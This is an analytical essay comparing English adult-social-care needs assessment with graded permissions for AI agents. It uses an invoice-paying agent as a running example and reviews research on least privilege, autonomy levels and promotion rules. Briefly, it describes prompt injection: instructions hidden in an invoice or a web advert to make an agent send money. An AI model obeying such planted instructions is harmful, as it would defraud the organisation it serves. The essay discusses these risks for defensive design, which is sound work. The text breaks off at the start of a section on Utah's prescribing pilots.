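# UK care needs assessment as a model for granting permissions to AI agents

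## How care assessment works, and the argument for copying it

In England, adults who struggle with everyday life because of illness, disability or old age get informal care, formal care or, often, both. Family and friends provide informal care unpaid, and they need no official permission to do so. Paid workers at a council, charity or company provide formal care. Before a council (the local authority responsible for adult social care) arranges formal care, its staff normally carry out a needs assessment, a legally required inquiry into whether the adult needs care and support, and what those needs are. The council then uses the findings to decide which services to arrange.

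Anyone who uses an AI agent faces a similar decision. An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as sending an email or moving money, as well as produce text. Someone must decide the agent's permissions: which tools it may use, which data it may see and which of its actions need a human's approval. An organisation could set these permissions the way a council settles care, by assessing first and then granting access in steps according to the findings.

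Researchers have written a great deal about both social care and AI agents, but no published work appears to compare care assessment with granting permissions to agents, so the argument for copying it has no standard version. A fair version has to start from what councils do, which is more specific than "assess, then provide".

### From first contact to a care plan

The procedure is set out in Part 1 of the *Care Act 2014*, most of which came into force in April 2015. Section 9 sets a low threshold, under which a council must assess an adult as soon as it appears to the council that the adult may need care and support. The council cannot refuse because the needs look slight or because the adult seems wealthy enough to pay for all their own care.

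A council has to assess a person who appears to need care, but wanting a service is not enough to trigger that duty. *Assessment of needs under the Care Act 2014*, a guide for practitioners from the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), gives the example of a person who asks for meals on wheels. The council has no duty to assess them if they ask because a neighbour's delivered dinners smell wonderful, but it does if they can no longer manage the steps of making a hot meal. The request is the same in both cases, so whoever takes the call has to ask why the person is making it.

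The *Care and support statutory guidance*, which councils must follow unless they have good reason to depart from it, lets staff pause between first contact and a full assessment while the adult tries some equipment, a small alteration to the home or reablement (short-term help to regain lost skills). Staff then see what need remains. The guidance is a little out of date. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Care Act 2014: supporting implementation* (2016), a web page last updated in October 2026, lists it as under review because Parliament changed some of the law it is based on in 2022.

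The assessment is mostly a conversation, and its length varies with the case. A phone call or an online form may be enough for simple needs, while complex needs can require several professionals. If staff doubt a person's mental capacity to make a decision, they should meet the person face to face. Adults who are able and willing may fill in the form themselves, but the council must then make sure their answers are accurate and complete. The council makes the final decision on eligibility either way.

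Whatever the format, section 9 requires the council to find out how the adult's needs affect her well-being, what she wants to achieve in daily life, and how far care could help her achieve it. Staff must also consider whether something other than care would help. They must involve the adult, any carer she has, and anyone else she asks them to involve. A carer is someone who gives informal care, and may also have a right to an assessment. An adult may refuse an assessment. The council is then required to carry it out only if she is at risk of abuse or neglect, or if she lacks the capacity to refuse and an assessment would be in her best interests.

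The Act sets no deadline for an assessment. SCIE considers an assessment complete when the practitioner clearly understands the adult's needs and circumstances from both the adult's point of view and the practitioner's, and says the practitioner should keep gathering information until then.

Under section 13, the council then decides whether the adult has eligible needs by comparing the needs it has found with national criteria. It gives her a written record of the decision and the reasons. If none of her needs are eligible, it gives her written advice on reducing them and delaying new ones. If some are eligible, it considers what could meet them, asks whether she wants its help and checks that she lives in its area.

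The council considers the adult's finances only at this point. If it would charge for the care, it carries out a financial assessment of what she has and what she could afford to pay. Section 18 then requires the council to meet her eligible needs if her resources are at or below a set limit. If they are above the limit, she can still ask the council to arrange care in her own home, and it must do so, though it may charge her for it.

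The last step is the care and support plan, in which the council lists the adult's needs, marks which are eligible, and states which it will meet and how. The plan includes a personal budget, which shows the cost of the care and how much the adult and the council will each pay. The plan authorises services, which can be visits from a care worker, equipment, a place in a care home, or direct payments that the adult uses to buy care herself. If the council decides after the assessment not to meet her needs, it must give her written reasons.

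Section 19 allows councils to meet urgent needs before carrying out any assessment. They also have no duty to meet a need while a carer is meeting it.

### The eligibility criteria

The test that councils apply under section 13 comes from *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015*. An adult's needs are eligible if three conditions all hold:

1. The needs arise from, or relate to, a physical or mental impairment or illness.
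2. Because of those needs, the adult is unable to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes.
3. As a consequence there is a significant impact on the adult's well-being, or there is likely to be one.

Six of the ten outcomes concern the body and the home: eating and drinking properly, keeping clean, using the toilet, dressing suitably, using the home safely, and keeping the home fit to live in. The other four are having family and other relationships, taking part in work, education or volunteering, using local services such as public transport, and looking after any child the adult is responsible for.

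"Unable to achieve" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers adults who cannot do something without assistance, and also those who can do it alone but suffer significant pain, distress or anxiety in the process, are likely to endanger themselves or somebody else, or take far longer than most people would. Trafford Council's *Eligibility for adult social care*, a plain-English version for residents, counts needing a reminder as needing help, so a man who can dress himself but has to be told to is unable to achieve that outcome.

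Much of the test is a matter of counting, such as whether a person is unable to achieve at least two outcomes. But the regulations do not define "significant", either for the pain in the second condition or for the impact in the third, and the Act lists nine parts of well-being, from personal dignity to the suitability of a person's accommodation. Staff use their judgement to fill these gaps, and to decide how long a period to look at when needs come and go. The criteria determine only which needs the council must normally meet. The plan sets how many hours of care an eligible need receives.

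### A woman of 82

For example, an 82-year-old woman with severe arthritis cannot wash herself properly or move safely around her home. Her husband does the cooking. Their daughter rings the council and describes a plain appearance of need, so the council must assess her mother.

Arthritis satisfies the first condition. For the second, the assessor goes through the outcomes one at a time. SCIE's *Quick guide to eligibility outcomes under the Care Act 2014* has examples that fit her closely. A person who cannot reach to wash all over is not maintaining hygiene, and using the home safely includes climbing steps and getting to the bathroom. That makes two outcomes she is unable to achieve, which is enough. The assessor would still ask whether she can fasten her clothes and reach the toilet in time, because the plan has to cover all her needs.

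Suppose she says that she does wash, and it turns out that she manages it alone, but it takes her fifty minutes and causes her a lot of pain. She still counts as unable to achieve the outcome, because the time and the pain are each sufficient grounds. An assessor who wrote "washes independently" would be correct about that but would wrongly conclude that she can achieve the outcome.

Cooking counts as a need only if she can't do it herself. If her hands no longer let her prepare food, she cannot manage her nutrition without assistance, and the assessor lists that outcome even though she eats well every day. The council would have no duty to provide meals, because her husband already does. If he cooks because he always has, and she could do it if she had to, she has no need for the assessor to record. The assessor has to ask which is the case, because the two households look the same from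 the outside.

For the third condition, the assessor might cite her dignity, her physical health and her control over her day. The council decides that her needs are eligible and gives her the decision and the reasons in writing. She says she would like its help, and a financial assessment shows that her savings are below the limit. Her plan might then provide a shower seat, rails and a care worker to help her wash each morning, with a note that her husband makes the meals. She could also take the money as a direct payment and hire somebody she likes.

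### The scale of the system, and the rest of the UK

Councils received 2.02 million requests for support from people new to social care in the year to March 2025, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Adult social care activity report 2024 to 2025* (2025). Of these, 1.30 million came from people aged 65 and over. People counted as new if they had received no long-term support in the previous three months. In the same year, new people had 244,000 episodes of short-term support intended to help them become independent again.

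*Adult social care client level data, England* (2026) reports that during 2025 councils assessed 613,000 people who had received no long-term council support in the previous twelve months. The monthly number ranged from 47,000 to 57,000. About 170,000 of the people assessed were between 75 and 84, like the woman with arthritis. On the last day of the year, 683,000 people were receiving long-term support, 486,000 of them in the community and most of the rest in residential or nursing homes.

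Dividing 613,000 by 2.02 million does not give the share of requests that lead to an assessment, because 613,000 is a count of people, not requests. The two series also cover years nine months apart and define a new person differently.

All of this is the law in England only. Wales has a similar duty to assess under the Social Services and Well-being (Wales) Act 2014, but a need is eligible there only if the adult cannot meet it alone, with the help of willing family or friends, or through services in the community. The husband's cooking would count at the eligibility stage in Wales, whereas in England it counts only afterwards. Scottish councils assess under section 12A of the Social Work (Scotland) Act 1968 and then decide whether the needs call for services. They commonly sort needs into bands of risk, from critical to low, and they do not charge for personal care such as help with washing,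 however much money the person has. In Northern Ireland, health and social care trusts carry out the assessments instead of councils, under older and more scattered legislation, chiefly the Health and Personal Social Services (Northern Ireland) Order 1972. All four nations broadly follow the same sequence of assessing and then providing, but the exact test, the charges and the responsible body vary.

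### An agent that reads invoices

The same council's finance office might use an AI agent to process the invoices that suppliers, including care companies, email to a shared address. The agent opens each invoice, picks out the supplier, the amount and the bank details, looks for the matching order and drafts a payment. A member of staff checks the draft and releases the money. After some months of this, the staff find the checking tedious, and the head of finance asks whether the agent could make the payments itself.

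Software around the model controls what an agent can do. The model inside the agent cannot access a bank account directly. It produces a request in a fixed format, for instance to pay a certain supplier £2,310. Ordinary software compares the request with a list of what this agent may do, then carries it out, refuses it, or holds it until a human approves. The permission is an entry on that list, together with any passwords or keys the software holds for the agent. The council can change an entry in a minute without retraining anything, and the model can still request things the list does not allow.

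The agent's job also divides into several permissions, even if it looks like a single task. The agent needs to read the mailbox, read the order records and write drafts. Releasing a payment and changing the bank details the council holds for a supplier are two further permissions. Each can be granted with or without a requirement for human approval.

Security engineers have a standard rule for such lists, called least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. Under this rule, an agent that drafts payments should not be able to release them, or to open the payroll system or the care records of the woman of 82, which may well be on the same network. But least privilege only sets the access for a task that has already been chosen. An agent whose task is to pay invoices needs to be able to release payments, and the rule doesn't help decide whether that agent should have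 the task. Someone has to decide that on other grounds, which an assessment might provide.

Suppose the council assessed AI agents the way its social workers assess people's care needs. The head of finance's request would start the process, as the daughter's phone call did. An assessor would find out what the job demands, how reliably the agent does it and what happens when the agent makes a mistake. The assessor would compare the findings with criteria that apply to every agent in the council, and record the decision with reasons. A document like the care plan would then list the permissions and the conditions on each. The financial assessment has no obvious equivalent, though the closest is probably asking who would bear the loss from a bad payment. The council could also use graded permission, which gives the agent access in steps, each allowing more actions or requiring less human approval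 than the one before. The agent might pay small bills from familiar suppliers for a while before it pays anyone else.

### The argument in six premises

The argument is that organisations should decide an AI agent's permissions the way English councils decide on care, by assessing first, applying a common test, and releasing access in steps that match the findings. This conclusion depends on six premises. If any one is dropped, it no longer follows, though a weaker conclusion might.

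1. Care and permissions are alike enough in what an assessment must find out. A social worker asks what the woman cannot do and what help would change. An assessor of the invoice agent asks what the job requires, what the agent can do and what harm it could cause. The premise is that these inquiries resemble each other closely enough for the methods of one to guide the other.

2. Findings can be turned into grades of access. It is one thing to learn that the agent matches invoices to orders correctly in nearly every case, and another to know whether it may therefore pay £200 unaided, or £20,000. In care, staff make this step with the eligibility criteria and the plan. The premise is that an organisation can make it for agents on some basis better than guesswork.

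3. The gate covers most of the access that matters. An assessment controls only what has to pass through it. The husband cooks without asking the council, and a busy clerk could give the agent a password without asking anyone. According to this premise, whatever gets round the assessment is small or harmless enough for the assessment to remain worth having.

4. The assessment can be trusted. The woman may play down her difficulties out of pride, and the council that assesses her also pays for much of the care. An agent may do well in a test and badly at work. The premise is that assessors can reach findings that are accurate enough to act on, even where somebody or something in the process pulls the result one way.

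5. Assessing first is worth the delay. While the council assesses the woman, she goes on struggling to wash. While it assesses the agent, staff go on checking invoices by hand, and suppliers may wait for their money. The premise is that the mistakes which an assessment prevents cost more than the waiting.

6. The result stays true long enough to act on. Arthritis gets worse, and husbands fall ill. The company that supplies the agent may replace the model inside it with a newer one over a weekend. The premise is that what an assessor found in March still describes the woman, or the agent, for as long as the council relies on it.

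## What is assessed: need, capability and risk

When the head of finance asks whether the invoice agent could release payments itself, an assessor could look into need, capability or risk. Need is whether the job requires the power to release money. Capability is whether the agent reliably pays the right supplier the right amount. Risk is how much harm a wrong payment would do. These can vary independently. An agent may be excellent at paying bills in an office that only wants drafts, or may confuse suppliers with similar names in an office that badly wants its bills paid.

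Premise 1 is that care and permission assessments have to establish much the same things. This is largely true of need, but much less true of capability and risk.

### Need

A care assessment is mostly about need. Under the *Care and support statutory guidance*, staff must establish the full extent of an adult's needs before they consider whether the needs are eligible or what care could meet them. They may look into the adult's finances at the same time, but what they find must not influence the needs assessment. Care staff are therefore already used to settling one question without letting the answer to another affect it, and this habit would help in granting permissions to AI agents.

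The closest software equivalent is the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave its classic form in 1975. Under this principle, a program gets only the access its job needs, regardless of how well it does the job or how badly things could go. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on the add-on "skills" that extend AI agents, applies the principle task by task, so the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another.

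*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A user asks it to summarise the open issues in one project, which takes two read-only tools. But if the user logs it in with one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every project the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. An assessment of need would cut the 40 tools to two without anyone having to judge how capable the assistant is.

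Organisations often don't assess what access a task needs. Agents typically have the same access to all their tools whatever the task, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), and the person who sets the task may know nothing about security. Companies gave human staff access by job role, and accepted that it was more than they needed, because reissuing it for every task was impractical. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this constraint doesn't apply to agents, because their tasks arrive as written text and software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. But the text can be vague, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated request may include more than the user intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research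 Priorities* (2026) bases the minimum access on the agent's current task and context, so the access an agent needs can also change midway through a job.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five levels at which to apply least privilege, and each raises a question about what the invoice agent needs. Which tools should the agent see? Does this step need the tool it has chosen? Which supplier and what amount may the request name? How much of each record should the software pass to the model? (An invoice from a care company may name the people its workers visited, and the agent doesn't need those names.) If the agent hands part of the job, such as reading a scanned page, to another agent, does that agent get only what it needs for that part?

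Care staff have to consider alternatives to care, and the head of finance could likewise consider alternatives to an agent for staff who find it tedious to check invoices against orders. The staff may need an agent that releases payments, or they may equally need a screen that shows the invoice and the order side by side, so that each check takes ten seconds. An assessor who asks only whether the agent is good enough for the requested permission will never find out which they need.

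The two methods differ over whose account of the need the assessor should believe. Councils must start by assuming that the adult is best placed to judge her own well-being, but agents are poor judges of how much access they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a less privileged one would have been enough.

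### Who the assessment is for

The council assesses the woman of 82, who is also the person who benefits and the person most likely to suffer if the assessor gets it wrong. With the invoice agent, these roles belong to different parties. The assessor examines the agent, the finance office benefits, and suppliers and taxpayers bear much of the harm. A generous assessment of the woman helps her at some cost to the budget, while a generous assessment of the agent mostly puts at risk people who take no part in the assessment.

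Section 1 of the *Care Act 2014* requires councils to have regard to the need to keep any restriction on a person's rights or freedom of action to the minimum necessary. The adult starts out free, and the council has to justify each limit. Least privilege, the corresponding rule for AI agents, keeps freedom of action to a minimum instead, so an agent starts with no access and somebody has to justify each permission.

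Greater ability can also lead to opposite decisions. A council provides a care worker because the woman cannot wash herself, so she should need less care if her arthritis improves. An organisation lets an agent release payments because it can do so accurately, and may give it more access if it improves. The *Care and support statutory guidance* requires assessors to consider an adult's strengths and capabilities, but the purpose is to find ways of achieving what the adult wants without services, so ability is a reason to provide less.

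The adult also has a legal standing that no agent has. If she appears to need care, the council owes her an assessment, which she can refuse under section 11 of the *Care Act 2014*. The duty applies again if she later asks for an assessment, or if the council thinks her needs or circumstances have changed, in which case she may refuse again. Her right to refuse does not apply if she lacks capacity or is at risk of abuse or neglect. If she is at risk but has capacity and still refuses, staff must assess her as far as they can, document this and keep in contact.

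Both exceptions protect the adult, and neither covers danger to other people, so a council cannot use section 11 to force an assessment on a man because his neighbours are afraid of him. Other laws, such as the Mental Health Act 1983, cover some of those cases. Danger to others is the main reason to assess an agent. No law gives the agent a right to be assessed or to refuse assessment. If its supplier won't let the council test it, the sensible response is to give it no access.

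### Capability as an upper limit

A robot that can run a warehouse by itself should not automatically have the same freedom in a care home. This example comes from *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots that treats capability as a property of the machine and bases permission on where it works, who is nearby and what oversight is in place. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same distinction to software. For example, a research agent may be able to write a valid order to a stockbroker but have no authority to place it.

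*Separating Capability from Permission*, published in July 2026 by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, turns the distinction into a procedure. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do on a five-level scale, from a model that returns a result when called to a system that could run an entire operation. The rating limits how much autonomy the agent could have but does not grant any. Reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, based on the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they lower the allowed autonomy. An application that is too risky even with a human in full control goes back for redesign. The paper points out that employers already work like this, since an employee may be fully able to do a task and still have to ask before doing it.

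ExxonMobil runs two AI systems one level of autonomy below what they can handle. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It could do the whole job unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers make decisions about oil wells, using about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but the company only lets it give advice, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and installing wrongly sized equipment in a well can't be undone. The company restricted both systems because of the possible harm, and it could later change either one's level without reassessing its abilities.

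Zheng and colleagues report no error rates or incidents for either system, so the cases show that a large company can use the procedure, but not whether it picks the right level. The procedure also has no step for assessing need, so an agent that is able and safe enough can have all the autonomy its rating allows, even if the job doesn't call for it. Least privilege takes no account of ability, so it would let an agent whose job is to pay bills release the money even if it paid the wrong firm one time in ten. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) partly combines need and risk by exposing high-risk tools to an agent only when the task requires them and the agent is authorised to use them.

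### Scoring the harm

To weigh risk separately, the council needs some way of comparing one permission with another. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security from December 2025, propose a formula for the risk of a single action:

R = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

The risk of an action, R, is the highest of its scores for confidentiality, irreversibility and scope. Confidentiality is how sensitive the data is. Irreversibility is how hard the action is to undo, and is lowest for reading a file and highest for sending an email. Scope is how far the effects could spread, from one user's session to systems that many people share.

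The table applies the formula to the invoice agent, with scores from 0 to 1. These scores are illustrative, not measured, though the 1.0 for sending a payment matches the risk that Shi and colleagues assign to transferring funds in one of their examples.

| Action | Confidentiality | Irreversibility | Scope | R (highest score) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an invoice | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
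| Drafting a payment | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sending a payment | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Reading an invoice gets 0.5 for confidentiality because a care company's invoice may contain names. A draft payment holds only the supplier, the amount and the bank details, and a clerk can delete it. Sending the payment uses the same data, but the council may never get the money back.

The average puts sending a payment only halfway up the scale, because the payment reveals little and affects few other systems. Neither fact reduces the loss if the money is stolen or sent to the wrong account, yet under an average, an action that scored 0.6 on everything would count as riskier than the payment. Taking the maximum prevents low scores in two respects from offsetting a high score in another. Reading and drafting tie on the average, but the maximum ranks reading as riskier. Many people would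 guess the reverse, since drafting sounds like the bigger step.

To meet the eligibility criteria for care, a person must have difficulty with at least two outcomes, so a single difficulty is not enough, however severe. An organisation that copied this rule for permissions would allow any action that was dangerous in only one respect, such as sending a payment.

Taking the maximum also has weaknesses. An action that is terrible in every respect scores no higher than one that is terrible in a single respect. The formula also scores each action separately, so it can miss dangers that come from a combination of actions. To deal with this, Parkinson and colleagues propose that no agent should have all three of exposure to untrusted material, access to sensitive data and a way to act on the outside world within one session. The invoice agent already reads email from strangers and sees bank details.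 If it could also send money, a fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice to make the agent pay him.

Likelihood is also missing, because Shi and colleagues designed R to measure only impact. An agent that pays the wrong firm once in ten thousand invoices has the same R as one that does so once in ten. SCIE's *Key Care Act principles for assessment and determination of eligibility* instead teaches social workers to define risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its impact. By that definition, the second agent would be a thousand times riskier if the errors were the same size.

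The scheme that Shi and colleagues propose scores trustworthiness separately. Software divides a trust score by R, and the agent may act unaided only if the result reaches a threshold. The trust score depends on factors such as the source of the agent's information and the model's confidence. In one example, a web advertisement contains a hidden instruction to transfer money. The trust score is 0.027, R is 1.0 and the threshold is 1.5, so the software stops the transfer and asks the user. But the trust scores in the examples never exceed 1. If 1 is the maximum, no transfer could reach the threshold at these settings, however trustworthy the agent, so they amount to a ban on unsupervised payments. Such a ban may be wise, but a council should know about it before adopting the formula.

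### Danger to others in care law

A defender of the comparison has a good reply to much of this, because the eligibility test for care considers need, ability and danger to others together. Under regulation 2(3)(c) of *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015*, an adult also counts as unable to achieve an outcome if doing so is likely to endanger others. The *Care and support statutory guidance* gives the example of a family member, possibly a child, who could be in danger when an adult attempts a task without support. So a father with a weak grip who can cook, but may well spill boiling water on his daughter, could legally count as unable to manage his nutrition. A guideline on adults with complex needs from NICE, which issues official guidance on health and care in England, goes further. It recommends that social workers assess risks, including risks of harm to others,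 in the same process as a person's strengths, needs and wishes.

This does show that one assessment can cover both need and risk, but risk has a different effect in each setting. The danger to his daughter helps the father qualify for support, while a danger to suppliers is a reason to give the agent less access. SCIE explains that an assessor deciding eligibility considers what may happen if the adult does not get support, whereas an assessor deciding on a permission has to consider what may happen if the agent gets it. NICE also advises social workers not to refuse care because a person with capacity makes risky decisions, but risk can be reason enough to refuse a permission to an agent.

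The comparison works better if the assessment is used to decide supervision instead of access. The father gets a care worker beside him at the stove because he cannot safely cook alone, just as the invoice agent gets a clerk who approves each payment because it cannot safely pay alone. Both need more human help when the danger is greater or their ability is lower, and less when they improve. Care assessment could therefore help decide how much oversight an agent needs in a job, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the agent should have the job. Some of NICE's advice to social workers would apply directly to agents, such as to avoid relying too much on labels like "high" or "low" risk and to specify how they will respond to whatever is raising the risk. For the invoice agent, "a clerk phones the supplier before paying into a new account" is more useful than "medium risk".

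Care law also has one procedure that grants authority on the basis of capability. The woman of 82 can ask for direct payments, and under section 31 of the *Care Act 2014* the council must be satisfied that she, or a person she nominates, can manage the money, either alone or with whatever help is available. She may spend it only on meeting the needs in her plan. The council must stop the payments if she can no longer manage them, and can demand the money back if she spends it on something else. This is a closer model for a permission than the needs assessment, because the council establishes the need first, then tests capability, then limits what the money is for. The consequences of failure are different for an agent, though. If the woman fails the test, she loses control of the money, but the council can still arrange her care. If the invoice agent misspends the council's money, the council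 cannot recover it from the agent, which has no money of its own.

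## Turning an assessment into grades of access

Premise 2 is that organisations can turn an assessor's findings into grades of access by some method better than guesswork. Councils have long had to do something similar with care assessments, and England has changed how its councils do it.

### Bands, a threshold and a package

Until April 2015, English councils used a framework called Fair Access to Care Services, which had four bands of need: critical, substantial, moderate and low. Each council chose the band at which it would start providing services, according to *Eligibility for Care Act support*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter. A man with moderate needs could therefore get help from one council but not from a neighbouring one, even if both had assessed him identically. A council could also change its threshold when nobody's needs had changed.

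The *Care Act 2014* replaced these local cut-offs with the single national eligibility test. A council may help people who fall short of the test but can't adopt a stricter one. Scotland still uses bands. Aberdeenshire Council's *Eligibility criteria for social work services* (2025) promises services to people with critical or substantial needs and directs people with moderate or low needs to support outside social work.

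A band is a rank, which helps a council decide who gets a service but not what the service should be. Two people in the substantial band may need very different help, if one cannot wash and the other cannot leave the house alone. A care plan is a package fitted to a person's particular needs. The shower seat, rails and morning visits suit the 82-year-old woman, but a neighbour with equally serious needs might have no use for any of them.

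An agent's permissions would likewise be a package, not a single score. Care law gives much less guidance on amounts. No formula converts severe arthritis into a number of visits, and Shelter explains that courts rarely interfere with an eligibility decision unless no reasonable council could have made it. Choosing services to match an assessment's findings is mostly a matter of professional judgement. An organisation that copied this approach would know what form its decision should take, but would still have to choose whether to let an agent spend £200 or £20,000.

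An agent's track record is easier to measure than a person's. A social worker can't watch the woman wash 500 times, but the invoice agent handles hundreds of similar bills a month, and a clerk can count how many it gets wrong. There have been several attempts to use this kind of evidence in proposals for graded permission.

### Levels named after the human's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role its user still has:

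1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when asked.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its work at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the job.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
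5. As an observer, the user can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from how much an agent can do with its tools. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day has a lot of autonomy, even if its only tool is a calculator. An agent with dozens of tools has little autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask. An autonomy level from one to five therefore describes only how closely somebody supervises the agent, not what its tools let it do.

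They also propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to revise the agent or the evidence. A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and setting, so adding a tool that can edit a database could invalidate it.

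To find an agent's level, testers would set a pass mark and run the agent on a group of tasks with no human help. If it passes, it is at level 5. If not, a person starts approving or rejecting its actions, then offers advice as well, and so on until it passes. For example, if the pass mark for invoices is 98%, an agent that scores 94% alone and 99% with a clerk approving its payments is at level 4.

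This is a clear way to turn a finding into a grade, but the finding is how little help the agent needs, which is mostly a matter of capability. The pass mark doesn't reflect what happens in the other 2% of cases, so an agent that labels holiday photographs and one that pays suppliers could both reach level 5 with the same score. Feng and colleagues suggest that a certificate could form part of a separate safety argument, but they don't present it as proof of safety. The certificates and the tests are both untried proposals.

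Outside certification would replace organisations' own thresholds for agent autonomy with a common one, roughly as the 2015 reform did with councils' thresholds for care. English councils may be more generous than the national threshold requires, but a certificate would have to set an upper limit on autonomy. Organisations should be free to give an agent less autonomy than its certificate allows, but not more.

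### Rules for moving up and down

A set of levels needs rules for moving between them. Weber and Taneja (2026) propose such rules in *The Digital Apprentice*. In their scheme, each of an agent's skills has its own level. For a new skill, the agent only watches people work. It then writes practice drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, followed by drafts that take effect once a person approves them. Finally, it acts alone while software monitors the results.

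A person can move a skill from watching to practice drafts simply by authorising it. After that, promotion depends on the correction rate, ρ, which is the share of the agent's outputs that a human had to correct in one batch of work:

ρ = corrected outputs ÷ all outputs in the batch

The skill moves up a level only if all of these hold:

- ρ is lower than it was three batches earlier.
- ρ is at or below a fixed limit.
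- Enough of the outputs reach a minimum quality score, if the organisation has a reliable way of scoring them.
- A human has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

If ρ rises above a second limit, or the incoming work looks too unfamiliar, the software demotes the skill at once without human involvement. To go back up, the skill has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. This asymmetry makes sense for payments, because a wrongful promotion can lose money permanently, while a wrongful demotion takes up some clerk time.

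An agent that needed no corrections in either batch fails the first condition, because zero is not lower than zero. It would stay at its current grade until it had made some mistakes and then stopped making them. An organisation could fix this by dropping the condition for any skill whose ρ is already very low.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious weakness, which is that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped reading. They recommend monitoring how carefully reviewers work and occasionally planting test cases. In the council, the test cases would be a few wrong invoices added to the clerk's queue each month.

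They also ran a small pilot, using material on how one professional works. One AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether the advice gave a realistic next step. The average score was 0.717 when the system only looked up passages in the raw material, and 0.957 after it had organised the material into a guide to the professional's method and style. The average fell to 0.930 when the prompts moved to a new topic, and a change of technique brought it back to 0.957. They gave no confidence intervals and did not check the AI's scores against human ratings. More importantly for premise 2, the pilot measured the quality of answers and did not test promotion, so nobody yet knows whether the rule promotes skills at the right moment.

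*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) assigns an agent one of four levels for each skill: shadow, assist, autonomous-sampled or full. In its example, a sales agent has the full level for deciding on its own which potential customers are worth pursuing, but stays at shadow for contract negotiation, so it only writes drafts there. Some actions, such as legal commitments and large refunds, need a human's approval whatever the agent has achieved elsewhere. Ordinary software checks the level each time the agent tries to act, and the agent cannot edit the file that holds its levels. Only a human can raise a level, but software may lower one after a serious failure.

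Larsen and Moghaddam call theirs a position paper and have not tested the design. They leave open how else an agent's results should change its level, and premise 2 depends on that step. They also suggest that a company's headline measure should be how long a skill takes to reach full autonomy, checked against how often skills get worse or have to be moved back down. A council that adopted this measure would be treating full autonomy as the goal for every skill, when some should probably stay at assist permanently.

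### The invoice agent goes up and comes down

Larsen and Moghaddam's levels and Weber and Taneja's promotion rule are compatible enough to try together on the invoice agent. The one-in-ten check in the table and all the figures after it are illustrative.

| Level | What the agent does with a bill | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Drafts a payment that nobody uses | Pays the bill herself and compares the two |
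| Assist | Drafts a payment | Approves or corrects it before any money moves |
| Autonomous-sampled | Releases the payment | Checks one payment in ten afterwards |
| Full | Releases the payment | Audits the records from time to time |

The agent already works at the assist level, and the head of finance is asking to move it to autonomous-sampled. The council limits the request to bills under £200 from familiar suppliers. It sets the limit for ρ, the share of drafts the clerk corrects, at 2% and measures it in batches of 200 bills. The clerk corrects 14 drafts in the first batch, then 9, then 6, then 3. In the fourth batch ρ is 1.5%, which is below the limit and well below the 7% in the first. The head of finance signs, and the agent starts paying small bills. Changing a supplier's bank details is a separate skill, and it stays at the shadow level.

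Three corrections in 200 bills is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that gets 4% of bills wrong would do at least that well about one time in 25 by luck. Each new batch also gives the agent another chance, so a mediocre agent may well pass eventually. Larger batches would help, but the clerk, who was already tired of checking, would have to check more bills.

Some weeks later a stationery company redesigns its invoices, and the agent starts reading the wrong figure as the total. Suppose this makes 5% of its small payments wrong. The clerk now sees only 20 of every 200 payments, and there is more than a one in three chance that all 20 are correct. A full batch of 200 checks now takes 2,000 payments. When the errors show up, the software immediately moves the skill back to assist, but by then the agent may have been overpaying the stationery company for weeks. Automatic demotion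 can still be slow because fewer payments are checked at the higher levels, so there is less evidence to trigger it.

For the same reason, a council might check more payments just after promoting the software than it plans to check later. It could also have the software hold any invoice with an unfamiliar layout, which is similar to Weber and Taneja's trigger for unfamiliar work.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

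The American state of Utah already uses a graded scheme for a decision with real consequences. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a local news report, confirms that it is now prescribing for some patients. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

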